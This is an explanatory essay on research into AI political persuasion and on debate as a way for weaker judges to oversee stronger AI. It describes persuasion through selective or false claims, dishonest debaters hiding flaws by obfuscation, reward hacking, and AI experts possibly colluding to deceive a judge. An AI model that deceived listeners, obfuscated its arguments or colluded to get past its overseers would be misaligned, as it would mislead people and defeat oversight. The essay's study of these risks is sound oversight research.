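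Conversations leave more room for skill than written messages do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a written message from it. Training a model with ten times as much computing made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training, known as post-training.

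The researchers also built a way to make models more persuasive that needs little computing power. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the listener's mind most. Leela's handicap bots work in a similar way, choosing moves that people answer badly. The method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o. Telling models to rely on facts and evidence also helped, while adapting their arguments to the individual listener added less than half a point.

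Size is only a rough measure of ability, and better post-training may also improve a model's reasoning. These results therefore show only that making models bigger is an expensive way to make them persuasive, not that ability matters little.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with fundraisers, the top tenth of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. Many returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a conversation about something else.

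| Persuader | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's lead over the debaters came largely from how fast it could write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached ones, though it was still about twice as persuasive as ordinary people. Some mixture of ability and knowledge therefore made it as persuasive as a champion debater, even without its advantage in speed.

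Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign, perhaps because most of those who signed already agreed.

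### Persuading with facts and with falsehoods

A speaker can be persuasive without being deceptive. In the 2026 comparison with experts, the number of factual claims in a conversation very closely predicted how far opinions moved. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation when it could write freely, and about 12 at human speed. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking models to use information didn't make them more persuasive overall, so the importance of facts may depend on the model.

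In the large 2025 study of conversations, fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 per cent to 62. The falsehoods themselves probably weren't what persuaded people, because when the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that models made more mistakes as they tried to find more to say.

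Listeners barely penalised falsehoods, though. In the comparison with experts, the share of a speaker's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' impression that the speaker had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Checking claims takes much longer than listening to them. At two minutes a claim, checking the 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation with the AI would take well over an hour.

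False claims may matter more when the position being argued is itself false. Both sides of an argument about taxation can usually find plenty of true facts, but few true facts support a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that people aren't inherently less susceptible to AI that misleads them than to AI that informs them. But instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the damage done by the misleading AI.

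Speakers can also deceive without saying anything false. Suppose a company has tested a drug in ten trials and it worked in only three. A salesperson could describe only those three, and each claim would pass a fact-check. A listener who knows nothing about the other seven trials can't notice the omission, however intelligent they are. A rival salesperson would have good reason to mention those trials.

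### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than the people in charge of them. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI, decides between them. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Suppose a debater claims to have done a calculation with 1,024 steps, each simple enough for the judge to check. The judge doesn't have time to check them all, so the debate narrows down the disagreement:

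1. The first debater states the result after 512 steps.
2. The opponent says which half contains a mistake.
3. They divide that half in two and repeat the process.
4. After ten rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

This makes exposing a flaw easier than hiding it, but only when the opponent can find the mistake and the judge can check it once it is isolated. For example, a doctored photograph might have one shadow that falls the wrong way, which anyone could see once it was pointed out. A flaw is much harder to expose if it is a slight bias in hundreds of separate judgements, none of them clearly wrong.

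Early tests of debate had mixed results. In experiments by Khan and colleagues in 2024, only the debaters could see the story that the questions were about. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But the debaters may have helped mainly by quoting evidence the judges couldn't see. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on problems where the judge could see everything the debaters could, and it didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

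### What happens as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings to measure how debate results depend on general ability. On their main set of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. They estimate that supervision by debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time if the strongest debaters were 400 Elo points above the original judge. In an ordinary contest, a side 400 points weaker would expect to score only 9 per cent. The estimate assumes that models of intermediate strength can also act as judges, and success becomes less likely as the gap widens.

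Other things matter besides the size of the gap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose an answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle. A copy of that model then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with having the proposer argue for its answer unopposed. The third and fourth columns show how often each model could solve the problems alone. The fifth shows the change in a score that gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones.

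| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone (per cent) | Judge alone (per cent) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |

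The first two pairs have almost the same gap in ability but very different gains, although a simpler prompt reduced the first pair's gain to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that hardly gained, the critic had no real advantage and the judge often summarised its objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to be sure of this explanation.

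Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. A critic who points to an input that makes a program fail gives the judge something to check, and further argument from either side doesn't change what the program does.

Debate also made human judges more accurate in a larger experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards. Judges who instead heard from a single AI expert, which might be arguing for either statement, didn't improve.

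Even after a debate, judges chose the false statement about two times in five. Their confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy, unlike in ordinary lie detection. Judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right three times in four. Combining several people's votes, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

AI judges gained less consistently from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When the debaters are much more capable than the judge, they have more to teach it, but the judge is also less likely to be able to tell which of them to believe.

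### When the judge can't follow either side

Sometimes even the honest debater can't find the flaw in a dishonest argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into many parts so that one is false, but neither side can work out which in a practical amount of time.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims, separately for each range, that it contains no factor of the number. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But identifying a false one would mean finding a factor, which could be as hard as breaking an RSA key. If the opponent challenges a claim at random, it will probably be true, and the judge may conclude that the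 whole argument is sound.

The quick test would settle this example, but most arguments have no such test. The paper proposes having the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be true, which doesn't require finding the false part. That helps in theory, under certain assumptions, but the judge in a real debate may still have to decide whether to trust the estimates.

More rounds may help a weak judge when the honest debater does know where the flaw is. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debates to train a model and deliberately weakened the judge. The weaker judge gained more from extra rounds, and with one additional rebuttal it nearly matched the final accuracy under the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues found something different, probably because they didn't use the judges' verdicts to train the debaters.

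Very weak judges may do better when AI experts collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI experts worked through their disagreement step by step until they reached a shared answer. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3 per cent on average but made two stronger judges' results 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The weakest judge apparently found it easier to check a series of small agreed steps than to choose between two sophisticated arguments. But if both experts make the same mistake, or cooperate to deceive the judge, there is no opponent to expose the error or deception.
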